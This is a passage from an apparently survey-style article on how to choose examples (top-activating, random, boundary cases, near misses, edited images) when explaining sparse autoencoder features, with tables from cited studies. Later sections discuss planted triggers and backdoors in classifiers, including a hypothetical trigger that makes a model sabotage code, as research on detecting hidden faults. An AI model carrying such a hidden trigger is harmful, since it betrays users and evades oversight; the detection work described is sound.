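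Top examples can influence a method that doesn't use examples directly. SAEVerbalizer adds a feature's direction to the internal activity of a language model, which writes a description without seeing any text that activates the feature. Meng and colleagues trained it on up to 48,000 existing labels, which other models had written from top-activating texts. They kept only labels whose top texts had a coherent pattern. The best version agreed with 52–81% of labels from the same source, depending on the test set. As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, agreement doesn't prove that a description is correct. If the original labels were too narrow, the model could learn to write descriptions that are too narrow in the same way.

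For one feature, the existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and SAEVerbalizer generated "forever". The texts that activated the feature most strongly all peaked on the word "forever", which favors the shorter description. But only texts with weaker activations could show whether the feature also responds to "eternal".

### Whether the choice changes the score

A direct comparison seems to favor top examples. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, studied LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images. GPT-4o described neurons from five image–text pairs, which were either among the 20 strongest or random. GPT-4o then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word, and Grounded SAM 2, a model that finds described objects in images, predicted it for each part of an image. The score is the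 correlation between predicted and actual activations:

| Neurons that respond to | Top examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Images | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Both | 0.235 | 0.175 |

However, the test used only top examples. Xu and colleagues wrote the descriptions from the pairs ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 and tested them on those ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. A description would not score lower on this test for failing to fit the rest of the range.

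The random examples were also a weak comparison, because they came from all 23,000 pairs, not just those that activated the neuron. If a neuron responded to 1,000 of the pairs, five random pairs would include none of them 80% of the time, and GPT-4o would have to describe the neuron without seeing it respond. Even so, the random examples did surprisingly well, particularly for neurons that respond to images. The study is good evidence that a description should draw on examples that activate the neuron, but it gives little help in choosing between top examples and bands.

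Any such comparison needs a lot of features, because luck has a large effect on each score. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the labeling and scoring of SAE features while changing one part of the pipeline at a time: the body of text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the explanation, or the explanation's wording. They did this for about 250 features per experiment in each of two language models. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation,

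$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score across repetitions. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores, and a value near 0 means that repeating the process reshuffles them.

The table gives two kinds of score. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and the detection score measures how well a model can tell activating passages from others.

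| What changed | Simulation, two models | Detection, two models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 |
| Body of text | 0.03 and 0.16 | 0.15 and 0.41 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 |

A feature's score on one sample barely predicted its score on another sample drawn from the same text. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. In one of the models, the choice of sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%.

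The high values for wording are weaker evidence of reliability than they look, because rewording an explanation keeps the same examples. A feature that happened to draw easy examples would score well every time. A low ICC can mean that the scores are very noisy, but it can also occur when the features are about equally easy to explain, since there are then few real differences to measure.

Explanations remained similar by standard measures of text similarity even when their scores changed a lot. Much of the variation in scores may therefore come from which examples the test uses rather than from what the explanation says. But these measures can miss differences that matter. They would count "dogs" and "dogs on lawns" as similar, although the two lead to different predictions about an empty lawn.

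The choice of text mattered too, as it did for BERT. Part of the effect may reflect real differences between the texts, since a feature for program code will look different on Wikipedia. But that can't easily explain why the highest-scoring features also changed between two general collections of web text.

Average scores were much steadier. In one model, the average detection score only ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four bodies of text. Luck should also have mostly averaged out in Xu and colleagues' comparison, which used 800 neurons of each type. But a researcher who compared top examples with examples from bands on 20 features could easily find a difference that disappeared with a new sample.

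### From model readers to people

Nearly all the evidence on automated pipelines comes from models reading examples, and people may not learn from the same examples. Chiaburu and colleagues compared people with a model directly, but on a very small scale, using answers from 16 people about two SAE features in photographs of birds, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five of the images that most strongly activated each feature, with the activation of every patch marked low, medium or high, and described the concept. They then predicted the activations in ten new images, five strong and five random. Gemma, a language model from Google, did the same task from written captions of the patches.

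Gemma's predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Images that were hard for people also tended to be hard for Gemma. Across the 14 images where the feature was active somewhere, Gemma's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

This supports using a model to estimate which images people will find difficult. The study included only two features, so it can't show whether a model would agree with people about which features are easy to understand. It also can't show whether weaker examples would have helped Gemma and people equally, because everyone saw only top examples.

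One participant noticed the branches but wondered whether the feature had to do with the bird's habitat or size. A photograph of a branch without a bird would have helped settle this, but band sampling couldn't supply one because the dataset was made up of bird photographs.

Larger studies with people have the same limitation. Zimmermann and colleagues tested more than 1,900 people in 2023, and Colin and colleagues studied features of six vision transformers, but both used the photographs that produced the strongest responses as explanations. Kim and colleagues compared different ways of choosing examples in a pilot, but it had four participants and used groups of animals instead of a model's features.

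People and language models may benefit from different samples. A language model can take in 30 passages at once, while a person may look closely at only a few pictures. People also vary in how readily they see patterns. Among Bolukbasi and colleagues' six annotators, one reported 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets. Category-learning experiments suggest that people can miss what a category's members share when they see only a few, very varied examples. A mixed sample that improves a model's description might therefore confuse someone who sees only nine photographs.

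Separate rows might reduce that risk. One row could show three photographs from the top of the range, another three from the middle and another three from the bottom, each with its activations and its share of all activating inputs. Viewers could then more easily notice that the bottom row has no dogs, and they wouldn't have to find one theme that fits all nine photographs.

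## Boundary cases, near misses and counterexamples

Weakly activating photographs show viewers what else a feature responds to, but not where it stops responding. To see that, viewers need examples from both sides of the boundary, and someone has to decide where the boundary is.

### Where a graded feature stops

An activation is a number, so a feature has no boundary until someone picks a threshold $\tau$ and counts an input as a member if $f(x) \ge \tau$. Zero looks like the natural threshold for an SAE feature because most of its activations are exactly zero, though which inputs get zero depends partly on how researchers set up the SAE. The SAEs in *From Activation to Intervention*, by Gu and colleagues, keep an average of 32 features active in each small patch of an image. If they kept more features active, some patches where a feature's activation is now zero would get a small positive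 activation.

A better threshold is based on how the rest of the model uses the feature. Suppose that only one later unit uses the invented dog-or-grass feature, and that this unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f - 4.5)$. An empty lawn's activation of 4 then has no effect on the model's output, which is a good reason to treat the lawn as a non-member. If the later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f - 2)$ instead, the activation affects the output and the lawn should count as a member.

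Several later units with different cutoffs would give the feature several boundaries. If later layers just multiply the activation by a weight, there is no cutoff, and any threshold is chosen for convenience. Researchers can look for a cutoff by setting the feature to zero on inputs with higher and higher activations and noting when the model's output starts to change by an amount they care about.

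Some thresholds in use test whether an input is an excellent example and have little to do with a boundary. *SAEExplainer* counts a generated sentence as a success only if it reaches half of the feature's highest recorded activation. If activations followed the exponential distribution used earlier, only about 750 in a million activating inputs would pass.

With a threshold of 2, the dog-or-grass feature gives these examples:

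| Kind of example | Definition | Example, with activation |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary case | Activation close to the threshold, on either side | Street with a strip of grass (2.1) |
| Near miss | Looks much like the members but is below the threshold | Fox on sand (0) |
| Matched pair | Two inputs that differ in one property | Retriever on a lawn (9), and the same photograph with the dog painted out (4) |
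| Arbitrary non-responding input | Below the threshold, chosen without regard to resemblance | Plate of pasta (0) |

A boundary case is an example whose activation is close to the threshold, such as the street, even though it looks nothing like a retriever. Near misses are examples that look like the members. The fox is one because it looks a lot like a dog, although its activation is zero.

Whether something is a counterexample depends on the explanation as well as the feature. An empty lawn is an ordinary example of this feature but a counterexample to the explanation "dogs". The fox is a counterexample to "four-legged animals".

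### Winston's arches

The near miss comes from Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. The thesis describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. The program turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as which block supports which.

A teacher began with an arch made of a brick lying across two upright blocks, and the program stored the scene's network under the name "arch". The next scene was the same except that the uprights touched. The program classified it as an arch, and the teacher said that it wasn't one. Since contact was the important difference, the program added a rule that the uprights must not touch. The teacher then showed it a scene in which the uprights did not support the top block and said that this wasn't an arch either, so the program added a rule that they must. Finally,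 the teacher showed it an arch with a wedge on top. The program generalized the top block to any prism, the narrowest class in its memory that included both bricks and wedges.

Counting the possible rules shows why these scenes worked so well. Suppose the first arch has only three properties: the uprights stand apart, they support the top block, and the top block is a brick. Each property may or may not be required, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible rules, ranging from "all three are required" to "anything is an arch". All eight fit the first arch. The three later scenes cut the number to four, two and one. The table shows how many rules would remain after other choices of second scene:

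| Second scene | Is it an arch? | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Another arch with the same three properties | Yes | 8 |
| Arch with a wedge on top | Yes | 4 |
| Same as the first arch, but the uprights touch | No | 4 |
| The uprights touch and the top block is on the ground | No | 6 |
| Heap of blocks with none of the three properties | No | 7 |

A non-member that lacks $k$ of the properties rules out only the rules that require none of those $k$, which are a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all the rules. That is half of them if it lacks one property and one in 1,024 if it lacks ten. People learn little from a random photograph that the concept doesn't respond to, because it differs from the members in many ways, any of which could explain the missing response.

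The near miss excludes more rules than another arch of the same kind, but no more than the arch with a wedge, which excludes different ones. An arch that lacks a property shows that the property isn't required, but only a non-arch can show that a property is required. Every real arch has separate uprights and a supported top, so even a thousand arches would leave four possible rules, including "anything is an arch". Similarly, nine photographs of dogs on lawns can't show a viewer whether the concept requires a dog, a lawn, both or neither.

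A near miss can also show that something has to be absent, as with the touching uprights. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. These neurons need another source of positive activation, such as a constant or something that is nearly always present in the input. For example, a neuron might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(4 \times \text{grass} - 4 \times \text{dog})$. The photographs that activate it most would all show empty lawns, so a viewer would call it a grass neuron. Showing a photograph of a dog on a lawn, with its activation of zero, would correct this.

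The counting argument assumes that a concept is a list of required properties, but the dog-or-grass feature requires neither a dog nor grass. It activates on a dog indoors and on an empty lawn. A learner who considers only required properties would have to conclude from these two examples that the feature responds to everything, but it doesn't respond to a cat on a carpet.

If the learner allows any rule, there are 16 ways to sort the four combinations of dog and grass, each present or absent, into responding and non-responding. Each new combination the learner sees halves the number of rules that fit, whether or not it activates the feature, so a near miss has no special advantage.

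Winston's program would also have had trouble with this feature because it replaced "brick or wedge" with a broader class. A viewer who did the same with dogs and lawns might settle on "parks". The program could also go wrong if the teacher presented the examples in a poor order or changed several things at once, because it then had to guess which difference mattered.

### How people learn from contrast

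People don't find examples and non-examples equally easy to use. Hammer, Hertz and colleagues (2007), in *Classification with positive and negative equivalence constraints*, taught people categories using only pairs of objects, telling some people that the objects in each pair belonged to the same class and others that they belonged to different classes. Even when both kinds of pair contained the same amount of information, people differed dramatically in how well they could use them. They used same-class pairs intuitively and quite efficiently.

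*Category learning from equivalence constraints* tested people on categories defined by a simple rule. Those given informative same-category pairs categorized quickly, fairly accurately and much like one another. People used different-category pairs differently, even with the amount of information held equal.

Outside the laboratory, comparing two members of a category rarely gives the same amount of information as comparing a member with a non-member. *Comparison processes in category learning* argues that the two kinds of comparison differ both in what they can teach and in how much. Under Winston's kind of rule, for example, two members that differ in five properties show that none of the five is required. A member and a non-member that differ in five properties show only that at least one of the five is required, which leaves 31 of the 32 possible combinations of required properties.

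Comparing items from different categories is therefore most useful when the items are similar. *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, a study of how people learn faces, summarizes earlier experiments in which such comparisons helped most when the categories were very similar and the distinguishing characteristics were hard to find. The comparisons helped little or not at all when the categories were dissimilar.

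The wording accompanying a pair may also direct attention. *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format* describes how preschoolers learn invented nouns. Hearing "this is a dax and this is also a dax" may encourage them to look for what the objects share, while "this one is not a dax" draws attention to what differs.

### Similar photographs with different activations

Gu and colleagues tested whether contrast helps a language model predict the activations of SAE features. They took the features from two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and the photographs from four collections. NABirds and CUB contain only birds, Cars contains only cars, and ImageNet covers a wide range of everyday things. For each of the eight combinations of model and collection, they excluded features that were active too often, almost never, or mostly on the background, then chose 1,000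 of the remaining features at random.

Each feature came with five test pairs. The two photographs in a pair had to be more alike, in the vision model's representation, than 99% of random pairs. One had to be in the top 15% for the feature's activation, and the other had to activate it less than 15% as strongly. The weaker photograph is therefore a near miss, at least by the vision model's measure of resemblance. GPT-5.6-Terra used an explanation of the feature to predict which photograph would activate it more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

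The explanations used up to three kinds of image. Top images activated the feature strongly and had an overlay showing where. Low images had the lowest activations in the collection, and edited images were versions of the top ones with the feature turned down and up. These are the percentages correct for DINOv3:

| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description written from top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
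| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and low images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top, low and edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding low images to the top ones raised accuracy by about six or seven points for birds and cars, far more than adding edited images did. For ImageNet, low images added only 2.2 points. The results for SigLIP 2 were similar, with gains of nearly seven points for birds, 3.9 for cars and 1.7 for ImageNet.

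Although the researchers didn't choose the low images to resemble the top ones, any low image in a collection of bird photos still shows a bird, with a beak and feathers. A low image from ImageNet could show something unrelated, such as a teapot. The smaller gain for ImageNet is consistent with contrast helping most between similar things, but ImageNet also differs from the other collections in many other ways.

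Adding low images also increased the total number of images the model saw, and no condition added more top images instead. The counting argument suggests that extra top images would have helped less, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't test near misses as explanations, because Gu and colleagues matched only the test pairs for similarity. Low reference images might have helped even more if they had resembled the top ones as closely as the images in each test pair resembled each other. There was room for improvement, since GPT-5.6-Terra still got a quarter of the NABirds questions wrong when given all three kinds of image.

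Edited images helped less when the model had to put the evidence into words. In a smaller test with 200 NABirds features, adding edited images to the top and low ones raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when GPT-5.6-Terra saw the images directly. When it saw only a one-sentence description based on the images, adding the edited ones changed accuracy from 67.3% to 67.1%. One sentence may be too short to describe the differences the images show.

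### How the edited images are made

Images that activate a feature weakly differ in many ways from those that activate it most strongly. An edited image is supposed to differ from its original only in what the feature represents. Gu and colleagues make edited images by changing a vision model's internal activity and turning the result back into a picture.

They start with a photograph that activates the feature and find the patches responsible for at least 80% of its total activation, using at least four patches. If $h$ is the model's activity for one of these patches, $z_k$ the feature's activation there and $w_k$ the feature's direction, the edited activity is

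$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k.$$

The factor $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit. If a feature's activation is 5, setting $\gamma = 0$ subtracts $5w_k$, removing the feature, while $\gamma = 2$ adds $5w_k$, doubling it. Everything else in $h$ stays the same, so the edit doesn't introduce the SAE's reconstruction errors. The edited activity then passes through the rest of the vision model, and a separate network trained to rebuild images from such activity produces the picture.

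This method produces a matched pair without anyone having to design it, because it needs only the feature's direction. A researcher who paints the dog out of a photograph must already suspect that dogs matter. In one of the paper's examples, the top and low images suggested that a feature responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have responded to the tail's pose or to whether the bird was flying. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which supported the color explanation.

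But these edits often fail. When Gu and colleagues ran the edited pictures back through the vision model, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction (up if the edit was supposed to show more of the feature, down if less) only 64.4% of the time. Discarding the edits that fail this check would be an easy improvement.

Edits were more reliable for features of the vision model's summary of the whole image, where 87.0% moved the right way. The image-building network can't use that summary, so the researchers found the patch features that most influenced the summary and changed many of them together. The prediction test covered only the less reliable edits to single patch features.

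That may be why edited images sometimes reduced accuracy. On ImageNet with DINOv3, adding them to the top images lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%, and adding them to the top and low images lowered it from 76.9% to 76.2%. With SigLIP 2, both scores rose by about half a point. Each score comes from 5,000 pairs, so a difference of less than about two points could easily be chance, but the 3.3-point drop is less likely to be.

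Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broad categories make the stronger image easier to identify. That could explain why edits don't help, but it doesn't explain why they would hurt. The ImageNet SAE also reconstructed the model's activity less accurately than the other SAEs trained on DINOv3, so its directions may have produced more misleading pictures.

On birds and cars, edits improved accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Because the gains are so consistent, the benefit is probably real, but it is small. In two of the paper's smaller tests, each with 200 NABirds features, top images alone scored 63.4% and 70.6%, so differences between tests can change a score by more than the edits do.

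### Sentences written to order

For text features, a language model can write the contrasting examples. *SAEExplainer* trains a language model to describe SAE features. GPT-5.4-mini then reads each description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature strongly and five that should activate it weakly. The description's score is the difference between the two average activations.

For one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the strong sentences averaged 7.19 and the weak ones 0.01. With the default descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, the averages were 4.56 and 0.02. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods comes from the strong sentences, because the weak ones have nothing to do with the description.

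The training procedure makes better use of contrast, but it contrasts descriptions instead of texts. For each feature, the model being trained proposes six descriptions, and another model writes four texts for each. A description's score is the highest activation any of its texts produces. Training then pushes the model toward the best description and away from something like a near miss, usually the highest-scoring description at least 15% below the best. During training, the description of one feature changed from "references to naval ships and their specifications", which produced no successful sentences, to one about building and commissioning ships for the Royal Navy, which succeeded every time.

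*SAEExplainer* also used near misses in a test with people. For each of 50 features, three annotators read a description and two texts with similar meanings, one that activated the feature strongly and one that did not activate it at all, and had to pick the activating text. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average. The annotators averaged 43.67 with the new descriptions, 40.67 with Claude's and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's defaults. Three annotators is a very small sample, but the near misses exposed weaknesses in the default descriptions that the unrelated sentences could not.

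### Reading boundary cases

Examples near the threshold are harder to use than near misses. Patil and colleagues' experiment with lines showed that people can learn a category badly from cases near its boundary even when every label is right. With features, it may also be unclear how the examples relate to the concept.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature that activates most strongly on passages about nuclear weapons. At weaker activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, the highlighted words include "troops", "threat" and "states". Someone who saw only these weaker passages might guess war or foreign affairs rather than nuclear weapons. Someone who had also seen the strongest passages could read the weaker ones as broadening the theme, though some might be noise.

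Noise here means small contributions from things unrelated to the concept. Suppose a photograph has 100 incidental properties, each of which randomly raises or lowers the dog-or-grass feature's activation by 0.1. Their combined effect is typically about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$. An empty lawn with an activation of 4 before noise would fall below a threshold of 2 only about 2% of the time. A strip of grass that contributes 1.5 would exceed the threshold about 31% of the time. A viewer who compared such strips above and below the threshold would be looking for a difference unrelated to grass.

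Matched pairs largely avoid this problem because both versions have the same incidental properties. Painting the dog out of the retriever photograph lowers the activation by 5, however much those properties add, as long as neither version's activation reaches zero. The editing has to be clean, since a smudge where the dog used to be could also affect the activation.

The caption should give both activations, not just say whether the feature responds. Removing the dog lowers the activation from 9 to 4, which shows that the dog matters and that something else in the photograph does too. With a threshold of 4.5, the caption would say only that the feature no longer responds, which seems to confirm that it is a dog feature. With a threshold of 2, it would say only that the feature still responds, which suggests that the dog makes no difference.

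## Which examples reveal a misaligned concept

The examples most likely to expose a wrong label depend on how the feature differs from that label. Someone checking a label usually doesn't know whether it is wrong, let alone in what way.

### Four ways to depart from a label

Let $F$ be the set of inputs that activate a feature and $L$ the set of inputs that fit its label. Two fractions measure how well they match:

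$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|L|}.$$

Precision is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. Recall is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. Here are four invented features, each of which someone has labeled "dog":

| Departure | What activates the feature | Precision | Recall | Example that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
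| Too broad | Any four-legged animal | Below 100% | 100% | Fox that activates it |
| Too narrow | Every dog except poodles | 100% | Below 100% | Poodle that doesn't activate it |
| Tracks a correlate | Leashes | Below 100% | Below 100% | Leash on a hook that activates it, or a dog without a leash that doesn't |
| Mixes meanings | Dogs or grass | Below 100% | 100% | Empty lawn that activates it |

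In the invented set of 1,000 photographs that activate the dog-or-grass feature, 400 contain a dog, so the label "dog" has a precision of 40%. A feature that mixes meanings produces the same pattern of errors as one that is too broad. The broad feature can be relabeled "four-legged animal", which covers everything that activates it, but the mixed feature needs a label that lists its separate meanings.

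Unlike with the other features, only inputs that fit the label activate the narrow feature. A viewer could look at all of those inputs, strong and weak, real and synthesized, and find nothing wrong. To find a missed case like the poodle, someone has to start from the label and test inputs that should activate the feature.

The same feature can be too narrow for one label and too broad for another. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activated on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. It didn't activate on the same misspelling in ordinary English, so it was too narrow for the label "typo". No ranking of activating texts would have included that English example. Dividing by zero in code also activated the feature, so it was too broad for "typo in code". They settled on errors in code as the label, though they suspect that other features represent other kinds of error.

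A correlated property is hardest to detect when it nearly always accompanies the labeled concept. *From Activation to Intervention* shows two features that activate on almost the same images and regions, though one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. The top images fit both descriptions, and a random sample would too if the two properties usually occurred together in the dataset.

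### The chance of seeing the fault

Suppose a share $q$ of the activating inputs would expose a wrong label. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen activating inputs include none of them is

$$(1 - q)^n.$$

If a concept's second meaning accounts for 10% of the inputs that activate it, a random sample of 20 of those inputs will miss that meaning about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$), while the 20 strongest examples will always miss it if none of its inputs rank among them.

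Top-activating examples, by contrast, are better than random ones at revealing a rare trigger that activates a feature strongly. Suppose a million inputs activate a feature, and 100 of them, or 0.01%, contain a trigger that activates it more strongly than anything else. The top 20 examples will all contain the trigger, while a random sample of 20 has only about a 0.2% chance of including it.

| Twenty examples | Chance of showing a common, weak second meaning | Chance of showing a rare, strong trigger |
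|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 0% | 100% |
| 20 at random | 88% | 0.2% |
| The 10 strongest and 10 at random | 65% | 100% |

Neither choice is better in general. Splitting the set lowers the chance of finding the common meaning but avoids the zero and near-zero chances. It also keeps viewers from mistaking the trigger for the whole concept, as they would if they saw only the top 20 examples, which would all contain it.

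The top examples greatly exaggerate small differences in activation strength, so a second meaning can disappear from them even if it is only slightly weaker. Suppose 900,000 activating inputs have the main meaning and 100,000 have the second, and both sets of activations follow exponential distributions. If the two means are equal, about two of the top 20 examples will show the second meaning. If the second mean is 20% lower, the expected number drops to about 0.15, and roughly 86% of the time the top 20 will contain no examples of it. If the second mean is 25% higher, about half of the top 20 will show the second meaning.

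Real examples can't show a trigger that isn't in the dataset. Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens for inputs that activated the features of an SAE with about 131,000 features. On average, 30% of the features in a layer activated no more than 200 times, and 15% never activated. A trigger behind 1 in 10,000 of a feature's activations has only a 2% chance of appearing among 200 of them. Some features never activated because the passages were only 256 tokens long. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of features never activated.

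Synthesized text can activate a feature more strongly than any text in a dataset. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests a model that receives a feature's direction and writes text to activate it. For 31% of 512 SAE features, the best of eight texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in a 10-million-token corpus. For 11%, none of the eight activated it at all. The synthesized texts also explained features less well than corpus passages did, and the paper calls them "specific but narrow". They are therefore more useful for finding extreme examples that the corpus lacks than for learning the range of text a feature usually responds to.

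All these figures assume that viewers recognize a revealing example when they see one. If they recognize only half of such examples, the chance of missing a meaning that accounts for 10% of examples in a random set of 20 rises from 12% to $0.95^{20} = 36\%$.

### What extreme and typical cases are good for

The argument for checking the strongest examples has three premises:

1. A feature's largest activations have the most effect on the model's output.
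2. A wrong label matters only as far as the feature affects the output.
3. The top examples are the inputs with the largest activations.

If a feature's strongest activations affect the model's behavior most, a researcher with time for only 20 examples should look at the top 20. Templeton and colleagues accept that premise and doubt that very weak activations mean much. Their main causal evidence comes from experiments that set a feature to between three and ten times its natural maximum, or to large negative values, and then read the model's output. These experiments show that setting a feature to extreme values can change behavior, but they don't measure how much less effect an ordinary activation has than a top one.

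Even if stronger activations have larger effects on individual inputs, a weakly activating meaning can have a larger total effect. Suppose a concept's main meaning has an average activation of 1. A second meaning accounts for 10% of the activating inputs, with an average activation of 0.5, so it adds 0.05 to the overall average. A trigger that accounts for 0.01% of them, with an activation of 10, adds only 0.001, which is 50 times less. If effects are proportional to activation, the second meaning changes the model's output far more overall. But the trigger could still be more harmful, for example if it makes the model sabotage someone's code once in 10,000 requests, while the second meaning slightly changes the wording in one of every ten.

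The second premise fails when people use the feature as a detector. If a company raises an alarm whenever a "deception" feature activates, a weak response to fiction causes false alarms, whether or not it affects the model's output. For other uses, researchers can test the objection about weak activations by setting the feature to zero only on the inputs that don't fit the label. If the output stays the same, the extra meaning is real but doesn't affect the model's behavior on those inputs.

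The argument for typical examples starts from a different purpose:

1. People use a label to predict how a feature will respond to ordinary inputs.
2. Most ordinary inputs that activate it do so well below its maximum.
3. A random sample contains each meaning in roughly its true proportion.

A random sample of the inputs that activate a concept gives a fair estimate of the share that fit its label, with a known margin of error. If 20 random examples all fit, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of activating inputs don't. The 20 top examples can't be used to set this limit because they aren't a random sample.

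A limit of 14% is not very reassuring, though. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 examples, which is practical for a language model but tedious for a person. Random samples also include weak activations that may be noise, so a careful viewer might report a second meaning that doesn't exist. And the first premise is wrong for someone looking for a deliberately hidden trigger, which might never appear in ordinary inputs.

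Typical examples therefore suit a researcher who worries that a label will often be slightly wrong, and extreme examples suit one who worries that it will very occasionally be disastrously wrong. Neither kind of example helps with a feature that is too narrow, because both are inputs that activate the feature.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

These calculations give the chance that an example appears, but not the chance that people understand it. Researchers can test understanding by building a fault into a model and seeing whether people find it. Most of these tests concern a whole classifier rather than one internal feature, but a classifier's output for "dog" can fail to match its label in the same ways a feature can.

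In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a spurious signal by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one chosen class. To check that a model had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if the signal moved more than 85% of these images to the chosen class, and as sound if each signal moved fewer than 10%.

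They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the model might rely on irrelevant signals, and others did not. These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
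|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty models, and only when it was warned. That method requires someone to name the suspected concept in advance. The last row is the closest to explaining a model with real examples, and its median rating was the same for sound and faulty models.

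Whether examples reveal a misaligned concept depends partly on which inputs people examine. If an image has no hospital tag, an explanation of the model's response to it can't point to the tag. When Adebayo and colleagues used test images that contained the spurious signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. So the examples could reveal the fault, but only to someone who already had a test image with the signal. The study didn't test top-activating images or feature visualizations of single units, so it doesn't show that those would fail.

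*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown correlations. It compares explanations from faulty models with explanations from sound ones, which can show that an explanation contains information about the fault. But a person who sees only one model has no sound version to compare it with, and could easily miss a difference that a statistical measure detects.

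### Triggers that a dataset doesn't contain

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested synthesized images on the kind of fault that ordinary photographs can't show. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. Four were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the classifier label it "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as jaguar spots or wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the classifier label a photograph "cicada".

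Nine methods were used to synthesize images that would produce each wrong answer. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, with a 12.5% chance of guessing right. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none generally worked for the visual styles.

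The 2017 method of feature visualization showed no convincing success, but a version that generates the image with a small network did much better. Optimizing an image for the wrong answer worked better than optimizing images for ten internal neurons associated with that answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons usually represent a trigger together, and that each neuron also responds to other things, which distract the viewer.

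One of the most successful methods combined synthesized and real examples. It synthesized patches that caused the wrong answer, then searched natural images for patches that the classifier represented similarly and kept those that also caused the wrong answer. Viewers therefore saw recognizable things instead of strange textures. Showing the results of all nine methods together gave the highest score, though not by a statistically significant margin.

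Casper and colleagues didn't show any group real top-activating photographs, reasoning that a dataset can't reveal a trigger it lacks. But the training data did contain the triggers. For each of the four objects, they relabeled about one image in 1,500. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and roughly 1,300 per class, so some 850 images with forks would have been added to the 1,300 of real cicadas. About 40% of the training images labeled "cicada" would then show a fork, and a random sample of five would include at least one 92% of the time. Synthesis is most valuable to someone who has the model but not the training data that caused the fault.

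The planted faults were also easier to identify than many real ones in some respects. Planted triggers tend to be strongly linked to the wrong answer, and the participants chose from a list that always contained the right option, which someone looking at an unknown feature wouldn't have.

### Correlates that training put there

Ordinary training also produces classifiers that rely on correlates. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) looked for these correlates in a classifier trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the five internal features that contributed most to the classifier's answer. For each feature, people saw the five images in the class that activated it most strongly, along with heatmaps and versions edited to exaggerate whatever the feature detected, and then judged whether it detected part of the object or something that just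 accompanied it.

They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, across 357 classes. For example, the model relied on water for the otter class and on human hands for the rhinoceros beetle class. Top examples therefore exposed hundreds of spurious correlations, which seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues' result.

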